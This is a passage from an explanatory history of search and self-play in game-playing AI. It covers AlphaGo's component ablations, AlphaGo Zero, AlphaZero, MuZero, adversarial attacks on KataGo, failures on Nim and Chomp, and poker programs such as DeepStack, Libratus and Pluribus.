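The selection rule shows why variety would matter. If the policy gives its favourite move a prior of 0.40 and the correct move 0.10, then with equal Q values the correct move is first tried after about four simulations. If a more confident policy gives them 0.90 and 0.001, the correct move waits about 900 simulations, more than many positions deep in the tree ever receive. A policy that plays without search should rank the correct move first as often as possible, but in a search the correct move only needs a reasonable prior, because the simulations can then show that it is better. Silver and colleagues introduced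 this explanation with "presumably" and did not report a separate test of it.

The value network, by contrast, made AlphaGo stronger when it was trained on the self-play policy's games than when it was trained on the human-trained policy's games. A value network should predict how a game will end if both sides play well, so it helps to train it on games between stronger players, even if those players consider fewer alternatives.

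A policy used in search also has to be fast. Silver and colleagues tested a larger network that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Playing without search, it won 69% of its games against AlphaGo's standard policy network. When it provided the prior for AlphaGo's search, it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5 and the program examined far fewer positions.

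### Strength with parts removed

To measure what each part contributed, Silver and colleagues ran versions of AlphaGo against one another and against other Go programs. Each version had five seconds a move on the same type of machine, with 48 processors and 8 GPUs:

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
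| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1,517 |

Removing the policy network lowered the full program's rating by 813 Elo points, removing the playouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. The versions without the policy network still got a prior from a fast pattern-based policy, so the 813 points measure the deep network's advantage over simpler learned patterns. A search with no prior might have done worse.

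AlphaGo's policy network and search were much stronger together than either was alone. The policy network without search was rated 1,517 Elo, and search with neither network was rated 1,457. The combination reached 2,416, about 900 points above the stronger of the two. Tesauro and Galperin had found a similar effect in backgammon, where better players gained proportionally more from playouts.

The version rated 2,416 used a policy network and a playout policy trained on human games, with no self-play, yet it was rated 487 points above Crazy Stone. Imitation and search were therefore enough to beat every earlier program. Adding the value network, which was trained on self-play, brought the remaining 474 points. The gain attributed to each part depends on the order in which the parts are added. Starting from the policy network alone, adding search with the value network gains 660 points, and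 then adding playouts gains another 713.

The value network and the playouts seem to have made different errors. The value network estimated how a game between strong players would end, while the playouts played the game out to an exact score but used weak moves. A program that used both won at least 95% of its games against a program that used only one.

The ratings are approximate, because some pairs of programs played few games and the results do not always fit the Elo formula. For example, the policy network without search was rated 219 points above Pachi. That gap corresponds to an expected score of 78%, but the network scored 55% against Pachi.

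More hardware also helped, with falling returns. The team measured this with two seconds a move and 40 search threads, except where the table shows otherwise:

| GPUs | Search threads | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 40 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 40 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 40 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 12 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 24 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 40 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 64 | 3,168 |

The versions with 64 or more GPUs ran on several machines, with up to 1,920 processors. Going from one GPU to two added 557 points, but going from 8 to 176 added only 250. Removing any one of AlphaGo's main parts lowered its rating by more than the 250 points gained from that roughly twentyfold increase in GPUs.

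### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 the 176-GPU version of AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the previous three European championships. AlphaGo won all five formal games, which gave each side an hour and then three periods of 30 seconds. The two also played five informal games with only the 30-second periods, and Fan Hui won two of them. Less time for search may have made AlphaGo weaker, but five games are too few to establish this. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in the match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

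AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a much stronger opponent with 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016 and won 4–1. Lee had studied the games against Fan Hui and expected to win easily, according to SMARTmania, but DeepMind had trained the program for another five months. The component tests used the October 2015 version, so they are only a guide to the one that played Lee. Accounts of the hardware used against Lee differ. Press reports gave 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, the largest configuration in the earlier tests, while *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, a personal demonstration page, gives 48 of Google's TPU chips.

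### Move 37 and the loss in game four

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the commentators, nearly all of whom said that no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer and lost the game. After the match, Google put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this estimate came from the policy trained on human games.

Move 37 is good evidence that AlphaGo did more than imitate human players. Its human-trained policy alone would almost never have produced the move. The search must have simulated it often enough to find that it led to better results than the moves the policy rated more likely, as in the illustration above. *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* attributes this departure from the policy to the value network. That is plausible, since the network had learned from self-play, but AlphaGo gave equal weight to playouts, and the move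 alone does not show whether the network or the playouts rated it higher.

The estimate of 1 in 10,000 measures only how unusual the move was. Neither the estimate nor a single win shows how much AlphaGo would have lost by choosing a more ordinary move. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, nevertheless treats the move as a sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems, and Thore Graepel, another of AlphaGo's developers, was still basing arguments on it in 2026.

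Lee won the fourth game with move 78, a white stone wedged between two black ones. According to Google, this move also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo's play then deteriorated. IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025) reports that David Silver, the lead researcher, cancelled the team's plans for the next day so that they could look for a bug. They found none, and team member Ioannis Antonoglou told IT Brew that the "bug" had been Lee's move.

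The selection rule is one possible explanation. AlphaGo considered move 37 as its own next move from the current position, where every simulation began. To foresee move 78, it had to examine an unlikely reply by Lee further down the tree, where there were fewer simulations. With the priors from the illustration, the search would not yet have tried such a reply after 3,000 simulations through the position where Lee could play it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo could search from the new position once Lee had played the move. Its poor moves afterwards suggest that it also misjudged the resulting positions, through the value network, the playouts or both.

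In 2017, DeepMind used AlphaGo Zero, which started without human games, to test directly whether AlphaGo had needed them. Neither move could show this. The component tests couldn't either, because every version tested used policies trained on human games, and even the self-play policy began as a copy of one of those policies.

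## Learning from self-play without human games, 2017 to 2026

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned Go only from games against itself. DeepMind (2017) reported that it then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero had trained for three days by then, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

The main change was the use of search in training. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui searched only during matches. AlphaGo Zero also searched before every move of its training games, and its network learned to imitate the results.

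### Search as a teacher

MCTS usually chooses better moves than the policy that guides it. AlphaGo Zero turns this advantage into training data by repeating four steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself, with 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. For each position, it records what share of the simulations went to each move. At the end of the game it adds the result.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict both the shares and the result from the position alone.
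4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

AlphaGo Zero replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks with a single network that had two outputs. It used no playouts, so every evaluation came from the network unless the game had ended. The network received only the recent positions of the stones and the colour to move, without AlphaGo's hand-designed inputs.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from their targets:

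l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

- In the first term, z is the result of the game for the player to move (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it.
- In the second term, π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. The sum runs over all moves.
- In the third term, θ stands for the network's weights and c is a small constant. This term discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training positions.

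If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. For the second term, suppose the search divided its 1,600 simulations among three moves as 320, 1,120 and 160, or shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the network gave these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second term is about 1.18. It reaches its minimum of about 0.80 when the network's probabilities equal the search's shares.

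This is a form of distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the output of a slower process. After training, the network can immediately suggest some moves that previously took a search to find. The next search starts from this better prior and can improve on it again.

The search also gives each position its own training target, whereas AlphaGo's earlier self-play training reinforced every move in a won game. The Dwarkesh Podcast describes AlphaGo-style search as a way around the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many moves led to the result.

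The cycle can also reinforce errors. If the network gives a strong move a low prior probability and the search never tries it, training keeps that probability low. AlphaGo Zero reduced this risk by mixing random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the prior probabilities of moves from the current position.

### Expert iteration

Researchers at University College London independently developed the same method and named it expert iteration. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called the search the expert and the network its apprentice. They compared the search to slow, deliberate reasoning in people and the network to fast intuition, each of which improves the other.

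In experiments on a nine-by-nine Hex board, an apprentice network learned to imitate a plain MCTS program that ran 10,000 simulations a move. The network played about as well as that program without searching. When the network guided the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain program, a lead of about 600 Elo points. Doubling the plain program's simulations produced a win rate of only 56%, a lead of about 40 points. The network made the search about twice as slow, but its guidance improved play much more than the lost simulations would have.

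Anthony and colleagues also compared two training targets for the apprentice: the move the search chose, and the share of simulations the search gave each move. The network trained on the shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, although both networks predicted the search's choices about equally well. The shares contain more information because they show when two moves are nearly equally good.

Expert iteration learned stronger policies than AlphaGo's earlier self-play method, and learned them faster, when both started from the same network. Apprentices from late in training outplayed experts from earlier in training. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both used the same number of simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many. DeepMind used about 100,000 times more computation to train AlphaGo Zero than was used in these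 experiments.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

DeepMind trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days and published these ratings:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that played Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that played Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network without search | 3,055 |

Search during play added 2,130 points. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, almost as high as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui using search on 176 GPUs, and about 1,500 points above that version's policy network alone. This rating does not show what learning can achieve without search, because all the network's policy targets came from searches.

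Changes other than dropping human games also contributed to the 100–0 result. In DeepMind's tests, switching to a residual network, a deeper design with shortcuts between layers, improved AlphaGo by more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

Two comparisons more directly test the value of human games. DeepMind trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same training method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its games against professionals.

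These results show that a program can reach superhuman strength in Go without training on human games. They are weaker evidence that training on human games limits a program's strength, because Master also used hand-designed inputs and playouts.

### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with a separate network for each game. Silver and colleagues removed techniques specific to Go, such as rotating the board to produce extra training data, and kept almost all settings the same across the three games. AlphaZero always generated training games with its latest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero had switched to a new network only after it beat the previous best by a set margin.

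Judged by games at one second a move, AlphaZero passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. The fully trained versions then played 100 games against each, at a minute a move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | AlphaZero's positions per second | Opponent's positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 80,000 | 70 million |
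| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 40,000 | 35 million |

AlphaZero's scores correspond to leads of about 100 Elo points in chess and 400 in shogi. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

AlphaZero searched nearly 900 times fewer positions than its opponents, but it did not necessarily use less computation. Each of its evaluations required more than a billion multiplications in the neural network, whereas Stockfish added up weighted features of the position. The programs also ran on different hardware.

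Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, criticised the match for its fixed time of one minute per move, the small amount of memory and the use of a year-old version of Stockfish. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a longer match, played under conditions close to those of a computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a lead of about 50 Elo points.

AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did. Silver and colleagues took this as a challenge to the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. Stockfish later added a small neural network for evaluation, kept alpha-beta, and overtook Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. A learned value function therefore works well in chess with either alpha-beta or the Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaZero used.

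### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search used the exact rules to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero learned a substitute for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divided the system into three functions:

- The representation function converts observations, such as a board or images from a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
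- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value.

MCTS then runs on hidden states instead of real positions. During training, MuZero feeds the actions from a stretch of recorded play through the dynamics function for five steps. It adjusts all three functions so that their predictions at each step match the search's policy, the later results and the rewards. The hidden state only has to contain the information needed for these predictions, which may not be enough to reconstruct the board.

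MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It set a record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of a human tester. The learned model replaced the rules only inside the search, so MuZero still had to play the real games to gather experience, including 20 billion frames of Atari.

Extra search during play helped much more in Go than in Atari. MuZero had trained on Go with searches of about a tenth of a second, but it kept improving with searches of up to ten seconds, gaining as much as AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. DeepMind later reported a gain of more than 1,000 Elo points between a tenth of a second and 50 seconds, or roughly 110 points per doubling. In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero did well there even with one simulation,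 which amounts to following its policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model may be less accurate in Atari, and that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

A separate experiment on the Atari game Ms. Pacman varied the amount of search during training. MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions, but scored much higher with more. A comparable network trained by Q-learning, a standard method that does not use search, learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. In Atari, search therefore seems to have helped more during training than during play, although the evidence about training comes from one game.

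### What self-play relied on

In self-play, programs learned from games they played against themselves instead of from human games. This depended on three properties of board games. Their exact rules let a program simulate any sequence of moves without error, their clear results gave every finished game a correct score, and they could be simulated quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, about 19 per second.

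Few practical problems have all three properties. Engineers cannot train a self-driving car by letting it crash millions of times, and no rule determines whether an essay succeeded. MuZero reduced the need for exact rules during search, and DeepMind later applied it to engineering problems. AlphaProof, a later system for mathematics, gets a clear result from a proof checker.

Some human knowledge also remained in the design. The psychologist Gary Marcus cautioned in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero might contain its programmers' implicit knowledge of how to build a machine for problems like Go. Convolutional networks suit Go because its rules are the same everywhere on the board. AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi, which suit such networks less well, partly addressed this objection. AlphaZero also discovered the 12 most common human chess openings on its own.

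### The cost in 2026

Training a strong Go program from scratch through self-play no longer requires thousands of specialised chips. Eric Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, had cut the computation needed by a factor of 40. He put the current cost at a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program from random weights in 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs. It played 3.25 million games and ran about 100 billion simulations. Braun measured its strength at different search budgets against Stockfish 13:

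| Simulations per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

These ratings come from matches of 100 games and are not on the FIDE scale. The first 100 simulations added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137. The largest search took an estimated five seconds or less.

Braun also tried to save computation by training a predictor to decide how much search each position needed. The shortened searches agreed with much deeper ones more closely than uniform searches using similar total computation did. Yet programs trained on them were about 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. One explanation is that a short search mostly reproduces the network's own output, so the network learns little from it, even though the result may be accurate in an easy position.

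### Attacks on KataGo

Superhuman Go programs turned out to have serious weaknesses. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict the copy's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The most effective attack led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group. The attacker then slowly surrounded the ring, which KataGo rated as safe until it could no longer be saved. The same attack worked against other strong Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

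More search reduced the problem, but the attacker still won roughly 70% of its games when KataGo ran ten million simulations a move. Search can correct a network's error once it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. In these games, KataGo's network misevaluated the ring in successive positions, so the search had to reach the capture itself to detect the danger.

Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences: adding hand-made examples of the attack to KataGo's training, alternating rounds of training the attacker and the defender, and replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three programs. Most of the new attacks were further versions of the ring.

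The attacks are weak evidence about KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents. The attacking programs had access to its network and trained against it at length, and they otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat them. KataGo beats amateurs but loses to the attackers, so the results form a cycle, which Elo ratings cannot represent. KataGo's rating therefore did not reflect the weakness.

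### Failure on Nim

Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) linked such weaknesses in Go programs to an experiment with Nim, a much simpler game. Zhou and Riis used AlphaZero's method to train a program on Nim in *Impartial Games* (2022), which the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2026.

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one heap, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can find the right move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If any column has an odd number of ones, the player to move can win by making every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the sizes in binary are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The eights and units columns have odd counts, and removing the whole heap of 9 makes all the counts even.

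The program learned this much less well as the number of heaps grew:

| Heaps | Possible positions | How often the value network identified the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

With seven heaps, the policy was also barely better than random. More than four million simulations from the starting position failed to find any of the three winning moves. A conventional program that stored the result of each position could solve the whole game.

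A confident prior can keep the search from finding the winning move. In one five-heap position, the policy assigned a probability of 97.4% to a losing move. The value network correctly rated that move as bad, but the search still gave the only winning move about one of its first 65,536 simulations and about nine of its first 4.2 million. In a six-heap position with less confident priors, the search found the winning move within 65,536 simulations.

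Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to parity, or whether a count is odd or even. Changing a single match can turn a winning position into a losing one, and hiding one heap may leave no clue about who is winning, whereas part of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication. If the network cannot estimate the winner, the search has nothing to improve on, so the self-play games contain misleading results and training breaks down.

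A related problem occurred in chess. In one position from a game against Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after more than a million simulations. An alpha-beta program would normally find it almost instantly. Leela's policy had given the first move of the checkmate a prior of 16.5%, so the difficulty probably came later in the sequence.

### How far the Nim result extends

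Two control experiments support the parity explanation, but neither settles it. In the five-heap game, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables that stored a separate policy and value for every position. The table's policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, which suggests that the network was the obstacle. But the table and the network predicted the winner about equally well, and Zhou and Riis did not run this test with seven heaps, where the failure was worst.

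In the other control, each player could take matches only from their own heaps. The program learned to play well within ten rounds of training. But the best strategy in that game is to take one match at a time, so its success mainly confirms that the training program worked.

Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try every reasonable network or setting and were not trying to prove that AlphaZero's method could never master Nim. Their network read the heaps in order, although order makes no difference in Nim, and a different design might learn better. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis concluded only that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

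Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proved that a restricted class of shallow networks cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size when given only the current position. One solution is to also give the network the previous position. If all the columns were even before the opponent's move, the network only has to undo the change caused by that move. Riis notes that this establishes what such networks can represent, not what they will learn in practice.

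Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested a version of this idea on Chomp. Players take turns to choose a square and remove it with everything below and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. AlphaZero's method played perfectly in the games examined on square boards, where the winner can simply mirror the opponent's moves. Rectangular boards have no such simple strategy, and there it often went wrong. Showing the network several recent positions did not help, but adding correct moves from an exact solver to its training did:

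| Game | Correct moves, standard training | Correct moves, several positions shown | Correct moves, solver's moves added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 48.3% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | Not tested | 84.9% |

In both tests, all 60 Connect Four games contained errors. The solver scores faster wins higher, so some moves that Kong and colleagues counted as errors may still have been winning. But the program trained in the standard way also gave up winning positions, and in positions reached by random moves it chose a best move only 58.9% of the time. Training with the solver's moves raised this to 76.8%.

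## Poker, Stratego and other games with hidden information, 2017 to 2026

In chess, Go and the other games described so far, both players see the whole position. Poker players hold private cards, and in the board game Stratego the pieces face away from the opponent. The search methods of Deep Blue and AlphaZero do not work in such games, because a position there has no single value for a value function to estimate. Starting in 2017, researchers found ways to search despite hidden information, and their programs beat leading players at poker, Stratego and a variant of chess.

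### Why ordinary look-ahead fails

In a simplified poker game, Anna holds either an ace or a queen, with equal probability. Ben holds a king, which loses to the ace and beats the queen. The pot contains two chips. Anna can check, in which case the better card wins the pot, or bet two chips. If she bets, Ben can fold and give her the pot, or call with two chips of his own, after which the better card wins the whole pot.

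Anna should bet every ace. If she also bets every queen as a bluff, a call wins Ben four chips half the time and loses him two chips half the time, an average gain of one chip. If she never bluffs, every call loses him two chips. The value of a call depends on how likely Anna is to hold the ace, and therefore on how she plays each of her possible cards. A function of the visible position cannot give that value, because the pot, the bet and Ben's card are the same in both cases.

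Both players have to randomise. If Ben calls with probability c, a bluff earns Anna 2(1 − c) − 2c, or 2 − 4c chips. When c is one half, bluffing earns her nothing, the same as checking. If she bluffs with half of her queens, Ben does equally well by calling or folding. Neither player can then gain by changing only their own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Anna earns 1.5 chips on average, compared with 1 if she never bluffed and Ben always folded.

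Suppose the rules also gave Anna half a chip for checking with the queen. Ben should then call only three times in eight, because 2 − 4c equals 0.5 when c = 3/8. His correct reply to a bet has changed, even though everything that can happen after the bet is the same. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) gives a similar example with a hidden coin, in which changing the payoffs of an option the opponent turned down raises how often the player should guess heads from 25% to 75%. A program for these games therefore cannot search from the current position alone, as a chess program can.

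In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average, as Schmid explains. Poker researchers therefore measure a strategy's exploitability, which is how much more it loses to its worst possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. The usual unit is the mbb, a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet at the start of a hand). Folding every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, and professionals consider winning 50 mbb per hand sizable.

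### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most strong poker programs approximate an equilibrium by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The program plays against itself and keeps a running total, called regret, for each action at each decision point. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe a version with these steps:

1. At the start, all actions are equally likely.
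2. In each simulated hand, the program works out what every available action would have earned one player while the opponent follows its current strategy.
3. It averages these values, weighted by the current probabilities, and adds the difference between each action's value and the average to that action's regret.
4. At the next visit to the same decision point, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regret.
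5. The players swap roles and the process repeats.

Suppose a program is equally likely to fold, call or raise, and these actions would have earned −3, +1 and +2 chips. The average is 0, so the regrets are −3, +1 and +2. Next time the program calls a third of the time, raises two thirds of the time and never folds.

The method is "counterfactual" because it weights each decision point by how likely the cards and the opponent's actions are to lead there, assuming that the player tries to reach it. The current strategy may never converge. For example, if Ben calls too often, Anna's regret for bluffing falls and she bluffs less, so Ben calls less and bluffing becomes profitable again. However, the average of the strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

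In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and five public cards are dealt in stages, with three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. A variant of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) essentially solved the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^13 decision points. The no-limit version, where players choose the size of their bets, has about 10^161. Programs therefore solved an abstraction, a smaller game with only a few bet sizes and with similar hands grouped into buckets.

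This simplification weakened the programs' play. In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four professionals by 91 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands. In a later test, leading abstraction-based programs lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand to a method that searched for their weaknesses, over four times what they would have lost by always folding.

### DeepStack

DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) searched at every decision instead of storing a complete strategy. To search from the middle of a game, it carried two records forward. One was its range, the probability that it would hold each possible hand given its play so far. The other was a limit on the opponent's expected winnings with each hand they might hold. DeepStack then ran CFR on the next part of the game to look for a strategy that kept the opponent within the limit for every hand.

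The simplified game shows how such limits work. At equilibrium, a bet is worth 3 chips to Anna with the ace and 0 with the queen. If Ben calls with probability c, her bet is worth 2 + 2c with the ace and 2 − 4c with the queen. He must call at most half the time to keep her bet with the ace from being worth more than 3, and at least half the time to keep her bet with the queen from being worth more than 0. He should therefore call exactly half the time, a result that requires no assumption about how often she bluffs.

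Earlier programs made that assumption. If Ben assumed that Anna bluffed with 60% of her queens, he would always call, and she could profit if she stopped bluffing. This "unsafe" search often worked well in Brown and Sandholm's tests, but in one case it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb.

DeepStack could not search from the early rounds to the end of the game, so it stopped at the end of the betting round and used a neural network to estimate the rest. The network took the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges as inputs, and estimated a value for every hand that either player might hold. To train it, the team solved ten million randomly generated turn situations, which took more than 175 years of processor-core time. They then solved one million flop situations, using the turn network to evaluate later play. None of the training data came from expert human games.

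Moravčík and colleagues proved a bound on the exploitability of this method:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here ε is the maximum error of the value function, T is the number of CFR iterations in each search, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. More iterations shrink only the second term, so a longer search of the same depth does not remove the value function's errors. The guarantee does not cover DeepStack's actual play, because DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes to save time. It took three seconds per action on average, using one graphics card.

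In late 2016 DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 hands, and 11 did. DeepStack won by 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands, or by 486 ± 40 after a statistical correction for luck. Its lead was statistically significant against ten of the 11 who finished. The test program that had beaten the abstraction-based programs lost more than 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack. But the match did not show that DeepStack could beat the best players, because its opponents were self-described professionals, few of them specialists in the two-player game, and only the top three earned prizes.

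### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon, faced four leading poker specialists in January 2017. It first computed a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. According to MIT Technology Review's *Noam Brown*, this took several months and trillions of hands of self-play. The blueprint was detailed for the first two betting rounds but coarse for the last two. On the river, the final round, it grouped 2.4 billion possibilities into 1.25 million buckets.

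Libratus searched from the third betting round onward, and sometimes earlier. It used the blueprint to estimate the value of each opposing hand, much as DeepStack used its limits, and solved the rest of the game without grouping hands into buckets. If the opponent made a bet that the abstraction lacked, Libratus added the bet and solved again. A third component used the opponents' actual bets to decide which gaps in the blueprint to fill during the match.

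The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands, with a prize pool of $200,000. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (147 mbb per hand), which The Gradient's *Libratus* reports as significant at the 99.98% level. Libratus needed far more hardware than DeepStack. It used the Bridges supercomputer both to prepare its strategy and to play, according to PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017).

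The two programs show that search can reach expert level in poker when guided by either a neural network or a stored strategy. Their winning margins do not show which guide is better, because the opponents and the hardware differed. Search alone does not explain why Libratus won after Claudico had lost, since Brown and Sandholm also improved the blueprint's training and added the repairs during the match.

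Pluribus extended these techniques to six-player poker, as Fortune (2019) reported. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing. Pluribus looked a limited distance ahead, then let each player choose among several ways to play the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. Its plan therefore had to hold up against more than one style. Over 10,000 hands against changing groups of five professionals, Pluribus won about 48 mbb per hand. Renting the computing to train it would have cost about $144, according to *Upping the Ante*.

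### Brown's comparison of search with model size

In a TED talk in 2024, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had brought the same improvement as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Lecture slides by Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, illustrate the value of planning with a "medium-sized poker game" from the 2017 paper with Sandholm. That paper measured exploitability in reduced versions of hold'em, with and without search. Its most effective search method overall gave these results:

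| Game | Buckets | Exploitability without search (mbb) | With search (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flop game, few bet sizes | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Flop game, few bet sizes | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Flop game, more bet sizes | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Flop game, more bet sizes | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn game | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn game | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In the flop games, search with 200 buckets did about as well as a stored strategy with somewhat over 100 times as many. In the turn game, giving the stored strategy 100 times as many buckets only halved its exploitability, while search with 200 buckets cut it to a sixth. If that trend continued, a stored strategy would need about 180,000 times as many buckets to match search. Brown may have calculated this factor differently, but the two results are of the same order of magnitude.

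However, the trend cannot simply continue. Multiplying 200 buckets by 180,000 gives 36 million, and the turn game has only 55 million distinct situations for each betting sequence. If every situation had its own bucket, there would be no errors from grouping hands. A factor of 100,000 is therefore an extrapolation, and the flop games give a much smaller factor.

"Model size" here means the number of buckets in a stored strategy, not the number of weights in a neural network. Search also solved a more detailed version of the remaining game, so part of its advantage came from distinguishing hands that the stored strategy had grouped together. The result is strong evidence that search helped greatly in these poker games, but the multiplier does not directly apply elsewhere.

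### ReBeL and the limit of listing every hand

ReBeL (2020), by Brown and colleagues at Facebook, learned poker by a method closer to AlphaZero's. It redefined a position to include the probabilities of each player's possible hands, given the public information and both players' strategies. A position defined this way has a definite value, as in games without hidden information. ReBeL could therefore learn from searches in self-play, as AlphaZero did, whereas DeepStack had learned from random situations.

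ReBeL and DeepStack both have to list every possible hidden state, as Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, points out. This is manageable in Texas hold'em, where a player has 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. In Stratego each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, in more than 10^33 possible ways. Three programs for larger games dealt with this in different ways:

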